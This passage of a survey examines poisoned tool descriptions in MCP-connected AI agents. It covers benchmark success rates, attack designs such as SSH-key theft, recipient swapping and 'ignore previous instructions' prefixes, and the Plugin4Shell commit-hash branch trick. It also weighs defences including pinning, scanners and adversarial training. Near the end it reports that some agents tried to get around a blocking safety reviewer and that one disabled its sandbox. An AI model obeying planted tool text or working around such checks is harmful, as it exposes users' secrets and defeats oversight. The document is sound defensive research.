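Benchmarks often divide the number of successful attacks by the number of valid outputs. If a model faces 100 attacks, obeys 40, and produces 20 replies too garbled for the host to use, the attack success rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%. Wang and colleagues calculate the rate this way in MCPTox because some models produce many invalid outputs and would otherwise look safer than they are. But a reader who sees only the 50% doesn't learn that a fifth of the model's replies were unusable.

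Leaving cases out can also make a model look better. Shaikh and Montaruli exclude runs that ended in an error. Claude Fable 5 obeyed the attacker in 2 of its 465 remaining runs, a rate of 0.4%. In most of the excluded runs, the provider's content filter had stopped the request before the model wrote anything. Counting all of these as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, which is too high because a blocked request leaks nothing. But the 0.4% describes only the requests that got past the filter.

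A third problem is that an agent that fails to call any tool also avoids calling the wrong one, and most benchmarks record this as resistance. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that they did not measure how often their agents completed the same tasks without poisoning.

### The first large measurement

MCPTox (Wang et al., August 2025) tested 16 models on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. Four of the models could run with step-by-step reasoning on or off, which made 20 settings.

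Each test case paired an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. Language models drafted the cases from examples, and the researchers checked that one of the server's genuine tools could carry out the malicious action. For each case, they put the poisoned tool in the tested model's context beside the genuine ones, entered the request, and recorded which tools the model tried to call and with what values.

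There were three types of attack.

| Attack type | Cases | What the user asks | What the poisoned description demands | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with an explicit trigger | 224 | What time is it? | A clock tool requires the agent to read the user's SSH key first, supposedly for accurate timekeeping | 36.7% |
| Hijacking with an implicit trigger | 548 | Create a file | A "security check" tool requires the agent to read the SSH key before any file operation | 26.7% |
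| Altered parameter | 725 | Email a named person | An unrelated tool requires all mail to go to the attacker's address, supposedly for secure routing | 46.7% |

An attack has an explicit trigger if the user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do, and an implicit trigger if the user asks for something else and the poisoned tool interferes. The third type is the shadowing attack that Invariant Labs had tried on Cursor.

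Wang and colleagues built the descriptions from a trigger that specifies when the agent should act, the malicious action, and a plausible justification. In the email example, the trigger is any request to send mail, the action is changing the recipient, and the justification is secure routing.

The average success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. The lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off. Wang and colleagues think attacks that altered parameters worked best because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted, with only one wrong value.

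The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model usually ignored the planted instruction, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. MCPTox counts this as a failed attack because a call to an unfamiliar tool is easier to notice than a call to a trusted one. It might be no better for the user, since the call sends whatever values the model filled in to the attacker's server. The published attack success rates exclude these calls, so they are probably too low in this respect.

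However, the researchers recorded which tool calls the model attempted and did not check whether they caused harm. Some of those calls might have failed in practice, or a user might have refused them.

### Do the claims of MCPTox hold up?

Wang and colleagues report a total of 1,348 cases, but their three attack types add up to 1,497. Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MCPTox, use the larger figure. The 36.7% figure for explicit triggers is also hard to reproduce, since a simple average of the per-model results is about 31%. Neither discrepancy changes which type of attack worked best.

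The paper's most quoted claim is that more capable models are more susceptible because they follow instructions better. The best test of this is Qwen3, an Alibaba model family that Wang and colleagues ran in four sizes.

| Model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14b | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32b | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235b | 17.2% | 50.6% |

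The paper supports the claim by comparing the 8b model with the 32b model, but the other two sizes don't fit. The 14b model did better than the smaller 8b model, and the largest model did better than the 32b model. There is good evidence that reasoning has an effect, since turning it on raised the rate at which models obeyed poisoned tools by 22 to 35 points at every size, and nothing else about the model changed.

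Obedience doesn't rise steadily with capability across model families either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a stronger model than Phi-4 and obeyed about half as often. The attack may also have failed on some weak models only because it had more steps than they could complete.

Wang and colleagues tried to strengthen the attacks by wrapping the instruction in a tag reading IMPORTANT, or by putting a command to ignore all previous instructions in front of it. They report that the average rate rose by only 2.0 and 2.6 points respectively, although the per-model results suggest nearly 7 points for the second. With the IMPORTANT tag, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate instead fell from 42.2% to 9.3% for implicit hijacking and from 47.7% to 6.4% for altered parameters. Its rates rose slightly with the command to ignore previous instructions. The paper doesn't explain this difference. Claude's overall rate of 34.3%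 is therefore an average of results that range from 6.4% to 53.7%, depending on a few words around the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also tested attack instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that plants them in tool results, by placing them in tool descriptions instead. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the attacks written for MCPTox. With reasoning off, the InjecAgent attacks never succeeded.

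The paper gives two explanations. The borrowed instructions contain an action but no trigger, so nothing prompts the model to carry them out. A tool result is also the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many that have been there from the start. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding a trigger to the borrowed instructions and testing more than one small model would each have helped. The result shows that an attack written for one place may not work in another, but it doesn't settle Invariant Labs' suggestion that models give descriptions more authority than results.

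### More kinds of attack, and better-written ones

MCPTox covers only tool descriptions. In October 2025, *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the testing to tool names, parameters and results. It included 2,000 attacks built from 65 realistic tasks and 405 tools, and it actually ran the tools.

The benchmark has 12 types of attack, some of which combine others. A malicious tool might have nearly the same name as a genuine one, or a description that calls it the best tool in the world. It might have a parameter for information it shouldn't receive. Its result might contain a fake message from the user, a fake error that the agent can supposedly fix only by following the attacker's instructions, or a notice that another tool has replaced it.

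The highest success rate was 75.83%. Like Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more vulnerable. (They say in one place that they tested nine models and in another that they tested ten.)

The 12 attack types differ a lot in how much harm they do. In the paper's examples, one attack succeeds if the agent reveals which language model it runs on, and another succeeds if the agent shuts down a program on the user's computer. This makes a single success rate for all 12 types hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also measure whether the agent still completes the user's task under attack, and they combine this with the attack success rate in a score called net resilient performance. This helps to distinguish an agent that resists attacks from one that does very little.

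Both benchmarks use fixed attacks, but a real attacker could keep rewriting a tool's description until it worked. Li and colleagues automated this rewriting in January 2026 with a method called MCP-ITP. They tested it on the 548 implicit hijacking cases from MCPTox, in 12 model settings, and compared the results with those of the original hand-written descriptions.

Rewriting raised the success rate by more than 10 points in eight of the 12 settings. The rate rose from 59.5% to 82.9% for o1-mini and from 44.8% to 78.4% for DeepSeek-V3, but by less than two points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

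The largest gain, from 48.2% to 84.2%, was for GPT-3.5-turbo, but the starting figure is doubtful. In the MCPTox paper, the same model obeyed this type of attack between 1.2% and 6.8% of the time. The two papers share authors, test cases and a definition of success, so I would expect their baselines to be similar, and for the other models they mostly are.

 Neither paper explains the gap, and Li and colleagues ran each setting only once.

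### The models of 2026

The models in these three studies are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, including several current ones, and had the agents actually run their tools. To see whether frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building agents) offer any protection, they ran each model through 11 of them and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

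The agent connected to two MCP servers, one with five genuine tools for files and web requests and one with poisoned tools. The researchers planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to act as the attacker's. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a tool call aimed at the attacker or the secret, or if the attacker's server received a request. With 45 attack scenarios, there were 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 gave a valid result.

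Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers confirmed that the secret had reached the attacker's web server in only 255 runs, or 2.8% of the valid total. That figure underestimates real thefts, because about half of the successful attacks sent their data to a tool on the malicious MCP server. In the experiment, this tool only recorded the call, but a real attacker would have had the data at that point.

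The choice of framework made little difference. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the one without a framework was among them. The three exceptions were accidental:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios.
- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed.
- smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to have made the attacks more effective.

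Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that deliberately checks tool descriptions for planted instructions. The choice of model mattered much more.

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
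| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models obeyed poisoned tools far less often than its older ones, so the claim that more capable models are more susceptible no longer holds in general. But Mistral Large 3 obeyed twice as often as Mistral Large 2, so newer models are not always safer. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into training its models to resist, which is plausible, though they had no way to test it.

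Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 runs (42%) and cited the poisoned description, whereas every model in MCPTox refused less than 3% of the time. But in four of the ten runs where Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed, it identified the text as a prompt injection before making the call.

The researchers warn that these low rates might be higher for unfamiliar attacks. All 45 scenarios build on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training.

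In *Subverting Tool Arguments*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a genuine tool description a few words at a time until the attacker's value read like ordinary documentation. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, the rewritten descriptions both succeeded and escaped five detectors in 62.7% of cases on tasks from MCPTox and in 100% on tasks from MCP Security Bench. The test covered only 109 tasks across three benchmarks and included no Claude models, so it is unclear whether the models with the lowest rates would withstand such an attack.

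Cruder attacks also still work on some recent models. When Dai and colleagues added an instruction in IMPORTANT tags to tool descriptions from MCPTox, Qwen3.8-27B followed it 77.4% of the time with no detector in place.

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested tools that a website offers to an agent in the user's browser. They assumed the attacker controls a script on the page, such as an advertisement, and uses it to add a malicious tool. The tool's description told the agent to always call it before some ordinary step, such as sending an email. GPT-5.4 did so and leaked task data in 78% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 38%. The agents usually still finished the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

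None of these studies tests a Gemini 3 model on poisoned tool descriptions. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tests Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on attacks that leave lasting instructions in an agent's own files and skills. With OpenClaw as the host, such attacks on the AGENTS.md file succeeded in 56.7% of 30 cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 70% with GPT-5.4.

The larger GPT-5.6 models appear only in *Trojan Horse* (2026), a test of poisoned code repositories. Attempts to make GPT-5.6 Sol destroy something succeeded in roughly two-thirds to six-sevenths of cases, depending on the set of attacks, but each set had fewer than 30 cases. Success rates can also change a lot from one version of a model to the next. In the same study, data theft succeeded in at least 73% of cases with GLM-5.2 but at most 29% with GLM-5.3.

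### Why rates from different studies don't compare

Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the study by Shaikh and Montaruli. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), which has 32 test cases, reports success rates between 81% and 98% for the same model in three categories of attack. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rate was 34.3% in MCPTox and between 81% and 96% in those three categories. The model names stayed the same, so most of the difference must come from the tests.

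One reason is that the studies define a successful attack differently. If an agent calls the poisoned tool itself, MCPTox counts the attack as a failure, while Lee and colleagues count it as a success. Shaikh and Montaruli count an attack as successful only if the agent issues the call, not if it just writes it out. DeepSeek-R1 may also have used tools poorly in their set-up, which would count as resistance, but there are no results for unpoisoned tasks to check this against.

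How often agents obey also depends on the user's request. Dai and colleagues point out that requests in MCPTox often state an exact value, such as the path of the file to read, and that it is harder for an attacker to replace a value the user has given than to supply one the user left out. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports that attacks through poisoned repositories succeeded most often, and agents warned the user least often, when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests.

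The text around the attack also affects how often agents obey. In *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), GPT-4o obeyed poisoned tools 36.1% of the time with one way of composing the prompt and 14.0% with another. The average for all four models in that study was 22.6%, which is close to Shaikh and Montaruli's 22.9% only by coincidence. The four were older OpenAI models, while Shaikh and Montaruli's 18 ranged from almost immune to obeying half the time. Adding or removing a few weak models would change either average.

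The host can also affect the success rate, though results were similar for most frameworks. In *AutoRedClaw*, the success rate for attacks on AGENTS.md with GPT-5.4 ranged from 0% in one host to 76.7% in another.

The measured success rate for a type of attack can depend on very few scenarios. Shaikh and Montaruli report that parameter binding, an attack through a tool's parameters, was the most effective type, succeeding in 51.9% of 208 valid runs. A single scenario produces about that many runs across all their models and frameworks, so a differently worded scenario might have given a very different result.

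Even within one study, small changes in the setup can matter more than the choice of model. Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment to test which part of a tool's definition had the most influence. When only the description was poisoned, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both obeyed every time, although Claude had obeyed in only 38% of runs in the main experiment. When the researchers buried the instruction in a 1,203-word description padded with references to compliance standards, Claude ignored it in all 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed more often than before.

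## Can poisoned tools be caught before an agent reads them?

The success rates above were all measured with the poisoned text already in the agent's context. A host or a company can also try to keep that text out by showing users the full description of a tool, scanning the description, checking that it hasn't changed since somebody approved it, or accepting tools only from vetted sources.

### Showing users what the model reads

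Anyone who had seen the full description of Invariant Labs' adding tool would probably have refused it, since adding numbers doesn't require an SSH key. This check works only if the host displays everything the model will receive, including parameter names, default values and invisible characters.

The user also has to read every tool description. The real servers in MCPTox offered about eight tools each, so someone who connects five servers may have 40 descriptions to read. Reading them helps less against the attacks that Dai and colleagues generated, in which the attacker's value looked like ordinary documentation.

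### Pinning a description

With pinning, the host makes the comparison. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create another text with the same fingerprint.

Take the tool that offered a random fact of the day and later redirected the user's WhatsApp messages. A host that pins descriptions would handle it like this:

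1. When the user approves the tool, the host joins its name, description and schema into one text, always in the same order, and stores the fingerprint.
2. Each time the server returns its list of tools, the host calculates the fingerprint again before it adds anything to the context.
3. If the fingerprints match, the host loads the tool. If they differ, it blocks the tool and shows the user the old and new text.

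The fingerprints in this table are invented and shortened.

| Event | Description the server returns | Fingerprint | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves the tool | Gives a random fact | 7c1e | Stores the fingerprint |
| Second listing | Gives a random fact | 7c1e | Loads the tool |
| Third listing | Gives a random fact, and all messages must go to a new number | e09b | Blocks the tool and asks the user |

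The fingerprint has to cover everything the model reads, or an attacker will put the instruction in whatever the host left out. The host must also block tools it has never seen. Otherwise a server could leave the approved tool unchanged and add a second one, whose description would affect the agent even if the agent never called it.

*Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers on the public internet, uses a similar comparison to look for rug pulls. Its scanner requests a server's tool list, waits 30 seconds or calls one of the tools, and requests the list again. It reports a rug pull if a tool's name or the fingerprint of its schema has changed without a notification from the server. The scanner would miss a change made a week later or one the server announces, but a host that compares each listing with a stored fingerprint would catch both.

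Pinning does not help when a tool is poisoned from the start. The user approves the malicious description, the host stores its fingerprint, and every later listing matches. Trail of Bits built a fake spelling checker that collected the conversation once the words "thank you" appeared, and it would pass this check every time.

A remote server can also change its behaviour without changing the description that the host compares. For example, the operator of a weather service could start returning planted instructions with the forecast or saving whatever the agent sends. If a server runs on the user's own machine, the host can pin its software package too, but the user has no copy of a remote server's code to fingerprint.

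In the postmark-mcp attack of September 2025, the publisher changed the package's code but not its description, so a fingerprint of the description would not have caught the change. Pinning the package to one of its fifteen clean versions would have protected existing users until they chose to update, but anyone whose first install was the malicious version would have pinned that one.

Honest developers also edit their descriptions, and each edit causes a mismatch. If users see such warnings every week, many will probably accept them without reading them, as Weizman says they do with prompts to trust a folder.

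### Signatures and vetted registries

A publisher digitally signs a tool with a secret key, and the host checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed this exact text or code. This stops an impostor from offering a fake version under the publisher's name and lets an honest publisher update a tool without causing a false alarm.

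A valid signature doesn't show that a tool is safe. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version himself. AWS built and released the compromised version of the Amazon Q extension, so an AWS signature on it would have been genuine.

A registry can go further by restricting who may publish. *MCPGuard* (2025) describes a proposal by Narajala and colleagues in which only trusted administrators can register servers and agents. The registry gives each server a trust score that changes over time, and it issues limited-scope credentials only when an agent needs them. The proposal is aimed at "tool squatting", in which an attacker registers a server that passes for somebody else's. A company could run such a registry for its own staff, but public marketplaces that let anyone publish have to rely more on scanners.

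### How well scanners detect malicious tools

The simplest scanners search for known patterns. Cisco's mcp-scanner, for example, can check tool descriptions and schemas against ten sets of YARA rules, which malware analysts use to describe text to search for. The sets include rules for tool poisoning, credential theft and injected commands. This check is fast and runs entirely on the user's machine, but it can miss an instruction phrased in a way the rules' writers did not foresee.

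Other scanners use a second language model to check whether a description looks malicious. This should handle new wording better, but an attacker can run a similar model in advance and rewrite the description until it passes, which is how MCP-ITP works.

Neither method covers text that reaches the agent outside a tool's definition. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's scanner on 1,907 sessions in which an MCP server had supplied a list of tools. The paper excluded another 2,068 sessions, in which text arrived through files, web pages, the agent's memory and similar routes, because they had no MCP server to scan.

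Three papers measured how many malicious tools scanners flag. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested its own scanner on attacks from MCPTox. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated ten malicious servers of each of 12 types. *OverServe* (2026) used tools designed to make an agent call them repeatedly, which runs up the operator's costs.

| Study | Scanner | Test set | Flagged |
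|---|---|---|---|
| *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* | mcp-sec-audit | 491 MCPTox samples | 367 (74.7%) |
| *When MCP Servers Attack* | mcp-scan, from Invariant Labs | 120 malicious servers | 4 (3.3%) |
| *OverServe* | Five industrial scanners, one of them a review by a language model | 22 tools | None, for all five |
| *OverServe* | Four research detectors | The same 22 tools | 0, 1, 3 and 6 |

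The highest figure is less impressive than it looks. One of the most common warning signs mcp-sec-audit found in the MCPTox samples was the ability to write files, which many legitimate tools also have, so a scanner that flags it will presumably flag a lot of harmless software. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate "when capability indicators are present", but this means only that the scanner finds the signs it searches for.

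The 3.3% detection rate is a slightly unfair measure of mcp-scan, which analyses tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools, because many of the 120 servers attacked in other ways. All four servers it caught had poisoned descriptions. But the researchers made ten servers of each type, so it presumably missed most of the poisoned descriptions too.

The tools in *OverServe* don't steal anything, so their descriptions need not mention a key file or an attacker's address that a detection rule could match. In one task, they still raised a Qwen model's median number of tool calls from eight to 51, and the model reached the test's limit of 50 turns. Dai and colleagues found the same weakness in detection with attacks that did change what the agent sent. Their rewritten tool descriptions often got past five detectors.

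Scanning can itself be risky. mcp-scan has to launch a local server to list its tools, so any malicious code in the server's start-up routine runs before the scan finishes. Running the scan in a sandbox would be safer.

### False alarms

Many harmless tools have descriptions that resemble attacks. A payment tool's description might include an instruction to look up the customer's account number with another tool first, and shadowing attacks also contain instructions about other tools. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which compared scanners on 260 servers, found that Cisco's model-based judge labelled some harmless tools unsafe because they could do powerful things. The judge examined the tools' descriptions but not their code.

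*MalTool* (2026) tested scanners on tools with malicious code and on real tools that it assumed to be benign. VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, raised no false alarms on the real tools. Cisco's scanner raised false alarms in several categories. Combining scanners still left several kinds of malicious code hard to detect, including code that hijacks the user's computing resources.

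The combined scanner also flagged many of the real tools. Two of the researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 of the flagged tools, chosen at random, and found no explicit malicious behaviour. This suggests, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1.5% of the flagged tools were openly malicious, though the reviewers might have missed a well-hidden attack.

When poisoned tools are rare, a scanner's false alarms can far outnumber its real ones. Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools, ten of them poisoned, and a scanner catches 75% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will raise about 207 alarms, of which seven or eight will be real. Somebody will have to check the other 200, and the scanner will still have missed two or three poisoned tools.

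### How common are poisoned tools?

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) searched public registries with a scanner called MCPInspect. It identified six cases of suspicious tool descriptions on mcp.so, a large directory of MCP servers. The researchers checked whether each description contained instructions that could steer a model, and whether those instructions changed the agent's tool use when a host ran the server. They also checked whether the server was a deliberately vulnerable demonstration, so the six cases were not necessarily attacks.

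Six is a small number, but it counts only what MCPInspect could detect, and MCPInspect was one of the five industrial scanners that flagged none of the 22 tools in *OverServe*. The survey's better-known error rate does not show how many poisoned descriptions the scanner missed, because it covers flaws in the servers' code, such as a parameter that lets a caller run commands. The researchers confirmed such flaws in 37 of the 41 servers that MCPInspect had flagged as vulnerable, a precision of 90%.

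Attackers seem to have made more use of skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In early 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc put malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Digital Applied's *AI Agent Plugin Security* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills and more than 9,000 affected users. According to Own Your AI's *How to Vet AI Agent Plugins & Skills (2026 Security Guide)*, the attackers published the skills over three weeks under names that imitated popular tools.

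Both accounts are second-hand and come from commercial websites, so their figures may be unreliable. Digital Applied also cites an audit by the security company Snyk that found at least one security concern in 47% of ClawHub skills. These concerns include exposed credentials and excessive permissions, which are often just carelessness, so the figure does not measure how many skills are malicious.

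AIR, which sells security for agent add-ons, reports larger numbers. It built a malicious skill and says the skill spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also reports that 925 skills in active use on 134,000 agents had been hijacked through their repositories. AIR's summary doesn't make clear who hijacked them or whether those agents were harmed. The 26,000 figure is still good evidence that a marketplace can distribute a malicious skill widely before anyone removes it.

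### Plugin4Shell, or pins that nobody checked

Marketplaces for coding agents can protect users from such takeovers by pinning each plugin (a package of skills, tools and settings) to a reviewed version of its code. The pin is a commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of one saved state of a repository. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it.

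The attack exploits the way Git, the software that manages the code, looks up names. The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, as its author or by taking it over. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack then works as follows:

1. The marketplace reviews a harmless version of the plugin and pins its commit hash.
2. The attacker creates a branch, a separate line of development, and gives it that hash as its name. The branch contains malicious code, and the attacker makes it the repository's default.
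3. The agent asks Git for the hash. Git finds both a branch and a commit that fit, and chooses the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version.

Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right commit and then asked Git for FETCH_HEAD, the name Git normally uses for whatever it has just fetched. An attacker could also name the default branch FETCH_HEAD.

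To fix this, the agent only has to check which commit it has after the checkout and stop if that commit differs from the pinned one, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell*.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, without any action from the user. The malicious code reaches an installed plugin when the marketplace moves the pin to a new version, according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), so the attacker has to wait for that update.

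The risk also depends on the code host, because GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers allow them. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub cited this rule in response to the report, and the researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. The rule protects plugins stored on GitHub from the first version of the attack, but it doesn't stop the Gemini variant.

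AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared its account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor's pages show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | A release dated 16 June, whose notes do not mention the flaw |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | A change described as verifying plugin checkouts |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No entry about checking the installed commit |
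| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users, in favour of Antigravity |

Digital Matters found no CVE number for the flaw, so companies that search for vulnerable software by CVE would have missed it, as they initially did with Amazon Q. The evidence that Claude Code version 2.1.179 contains the fix comes from AIR, which says Anthropic confirmed it.

AIR also describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to accept because Amazon Q, postmark-mcp and Cline came earlier. And AIR sells a marketplace that it says was not affected. But there is good evidence for the flaw itself, since two vendors fixed it and the mechanism follows from how Git treats names.

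Many plugins may have had no pin to bypass. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins had no pinned version or fingerprint, so reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was on the default branch at the time. AIR describes marketplaces that do pin plugins. Both accounts can be true if pinning is optional, and a user would have to check the marketplace's catalogue to know whether a plugin is pinned.

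### What the MCP specification requires of hosts

The Model Context Protocol's rules are firmest about annotations, which are labels that a server can attach to a tool. Four of them are hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or might destroy something. The protocol requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, if a host skipped the approval prompt for every "read-only" tool, a malicious server could get its tools run without approval by labelling them read-only.

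The rule for descriptions appears to be weaker. In *Tool Metadata Poisoning*, gkanellopoulos quotes the November 2025 version as stating that descriptions "should be considered untrusted", with the same exception for trusted servers, and that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles. A host cannot simply discard a description, because the model needs it to use the tool. Hosts can reasonably disagree about whether "untrusted" means scanning the description, showing it to the user or limiting what the agent may do afterwards.

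Changes to tools get less attention. Under the June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a server that has declared support for change notifications should send one when its list of tools changes. This makes the server responsible for reporting changes, though the user may have reason to distrust it. The host decides whether to pin tools.

### Controls on the release pipeline

These checks protect the people who receive a tool. Publishers can also make it harder for strangers to tamper with a release the way someone did with Amazon Q. *Implementing Defense-in-Depth Security for AWS CodeBuild Pipelines*, a guide AWS published at the end of July 2025, expands on the advice in its bulletin.

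Its main recommendation is to start builds only when someone with write access to the repository adds code, so a stranger's pull request cannot run anything. AWS admits that this can be too strict for a popular open-source project, which would have to merge dozens of outside contributions daily without being able to test them first.

Such a project could instead filter builds by the contributor's GitHub ID. The example filter in AWS's guide includes the two characters that force an exact match. Those characters were missing from the filters in four of AWS's own repositories when Wiz examined them in August. The project could also run its builds through GitHub's automation system on CodeBuild machines, which keeps the repository's credentials out of the build environment, or use CodeBuild's newer comment-approval setting. According to AWS's *Pull request comment approval*, only administrators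 and people with write access can approve a build on Bitbucket by default.

AWS also recommends narrow access tokens. A token used to build outside contributions should work for one repository only, with permission to read the code and basic facts about the repository and to report whether the build succeeded. If the stolen Amazon Q token had been limited this way, the thief could have read code that was already public and posted misleading build results, but could not have committed the downloader or reached the .NET library.

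The guide also advises separate roles for test builds and release builds, so that a build running a stranger's code has no permission to change what the publisher ships. Such a separation can easily fail, as it did in the Cline compromise, where the two jobs shared a cache.

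## Can models be made to ignore poisoned instructions?

Some poisoned text will get past scanners and pins into the model's context, and whether it then does harm depends largely on the model. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, and a host can have a second model check what the first one reads or is about to do. These methods have sharply cut the success rates of known attacks since 2025. However, the laboratories' published tests mostly cover web pages, files and other content, not tool descriptions.

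### Ranking instructions by source

Some developers train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks text returned by tools below the user's request. The roles in a Codex context have a similar order of priority.

To teach this order, a developer builds training conversations in which two sources conflict. In one, the system message might forbid refunds above $100 while the user claims the limit no longer applies. In another, the user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a command to send an email. The developer rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source, which makes it more likely to do so next time. The training also needs conversations in which the lower-ranked text is harmless and useful, or the model will learn to ignore that text as well.

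OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's flagship model in September, gives Astra a score of 99.99% for resisting users who try to override the system message or the developer. OpenAI separately measures resistance to attacks like tool poisoning, where the user is normally the victim and the attacker's text comes from another source.

The hierarchy also depends on the host ranking each text correctly. Codex puts project instruction files in the user role, so a planted AGENTS.md has the same rank as the user's request. Even a correct rank may not be enough, since Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker partly by the wording.

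Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to make the source of text more obvious to a model, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Spotlighting marks untrusted text throughout, for example by replacing every space with an unusual character. The mark then appears next to each planted word, rather than only in a tag at the start of the passage.

### Training on simulated attacks

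In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model during training and rewards it for resisting. One round typically goes like this:

1. An attacking model plants an instruction in a file, web page or tool result that the agent will read during a simulated task.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A grader checks whether the agent obeyed the planted instruction and whether it completed the task.
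4. The developer rewards the agent only if it completed the task without obeying. The attacking model can earn a reward for succeeding, so that it keeps looking for new weaknesses.

The grader has to check the task as well, because an agent could otherwise earn full marks by doing nothing.

OpenAI calls its automated attacker GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that in its internal test of attacks through third-party content, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. This means the failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

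That test also uses GPT-Red, so some of the improvement may come from Astra learning patterns specific to that attacker. In one of its tests of jailbreaks, where users try to get a model to break its own rules, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had not used for training. It doesn't describe doing the same for the prompt injection score.

### Using a second model as a check

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, in this case safe and unsafe. A host can run one on incoming text before the agent reads it. The classifier gives the text a score, and the host blocks anything above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

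A host can instead use the second model to check whether a proposed tool call is safe, which doesn't require recognising the planted text. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, for example, a checker given both the user's request and the call to the email tool could detect that the recipient was wrong. A checker would also have received the stolen WhatsApp chats that were off-screen in Cursor's approval prompt.

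Codex has a check of this kind, called Auto-review. A second model assesses certain commands that the agent proposes to run outside the sandbox. If the second model classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar.

The agent then has to accept the refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting agents at the point where Auto-review had just blocked them. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. An agent that works around a refusal can defeat a check that worked correctly, much as Cursor's agent turned off the sandbox in Forever Security's test.

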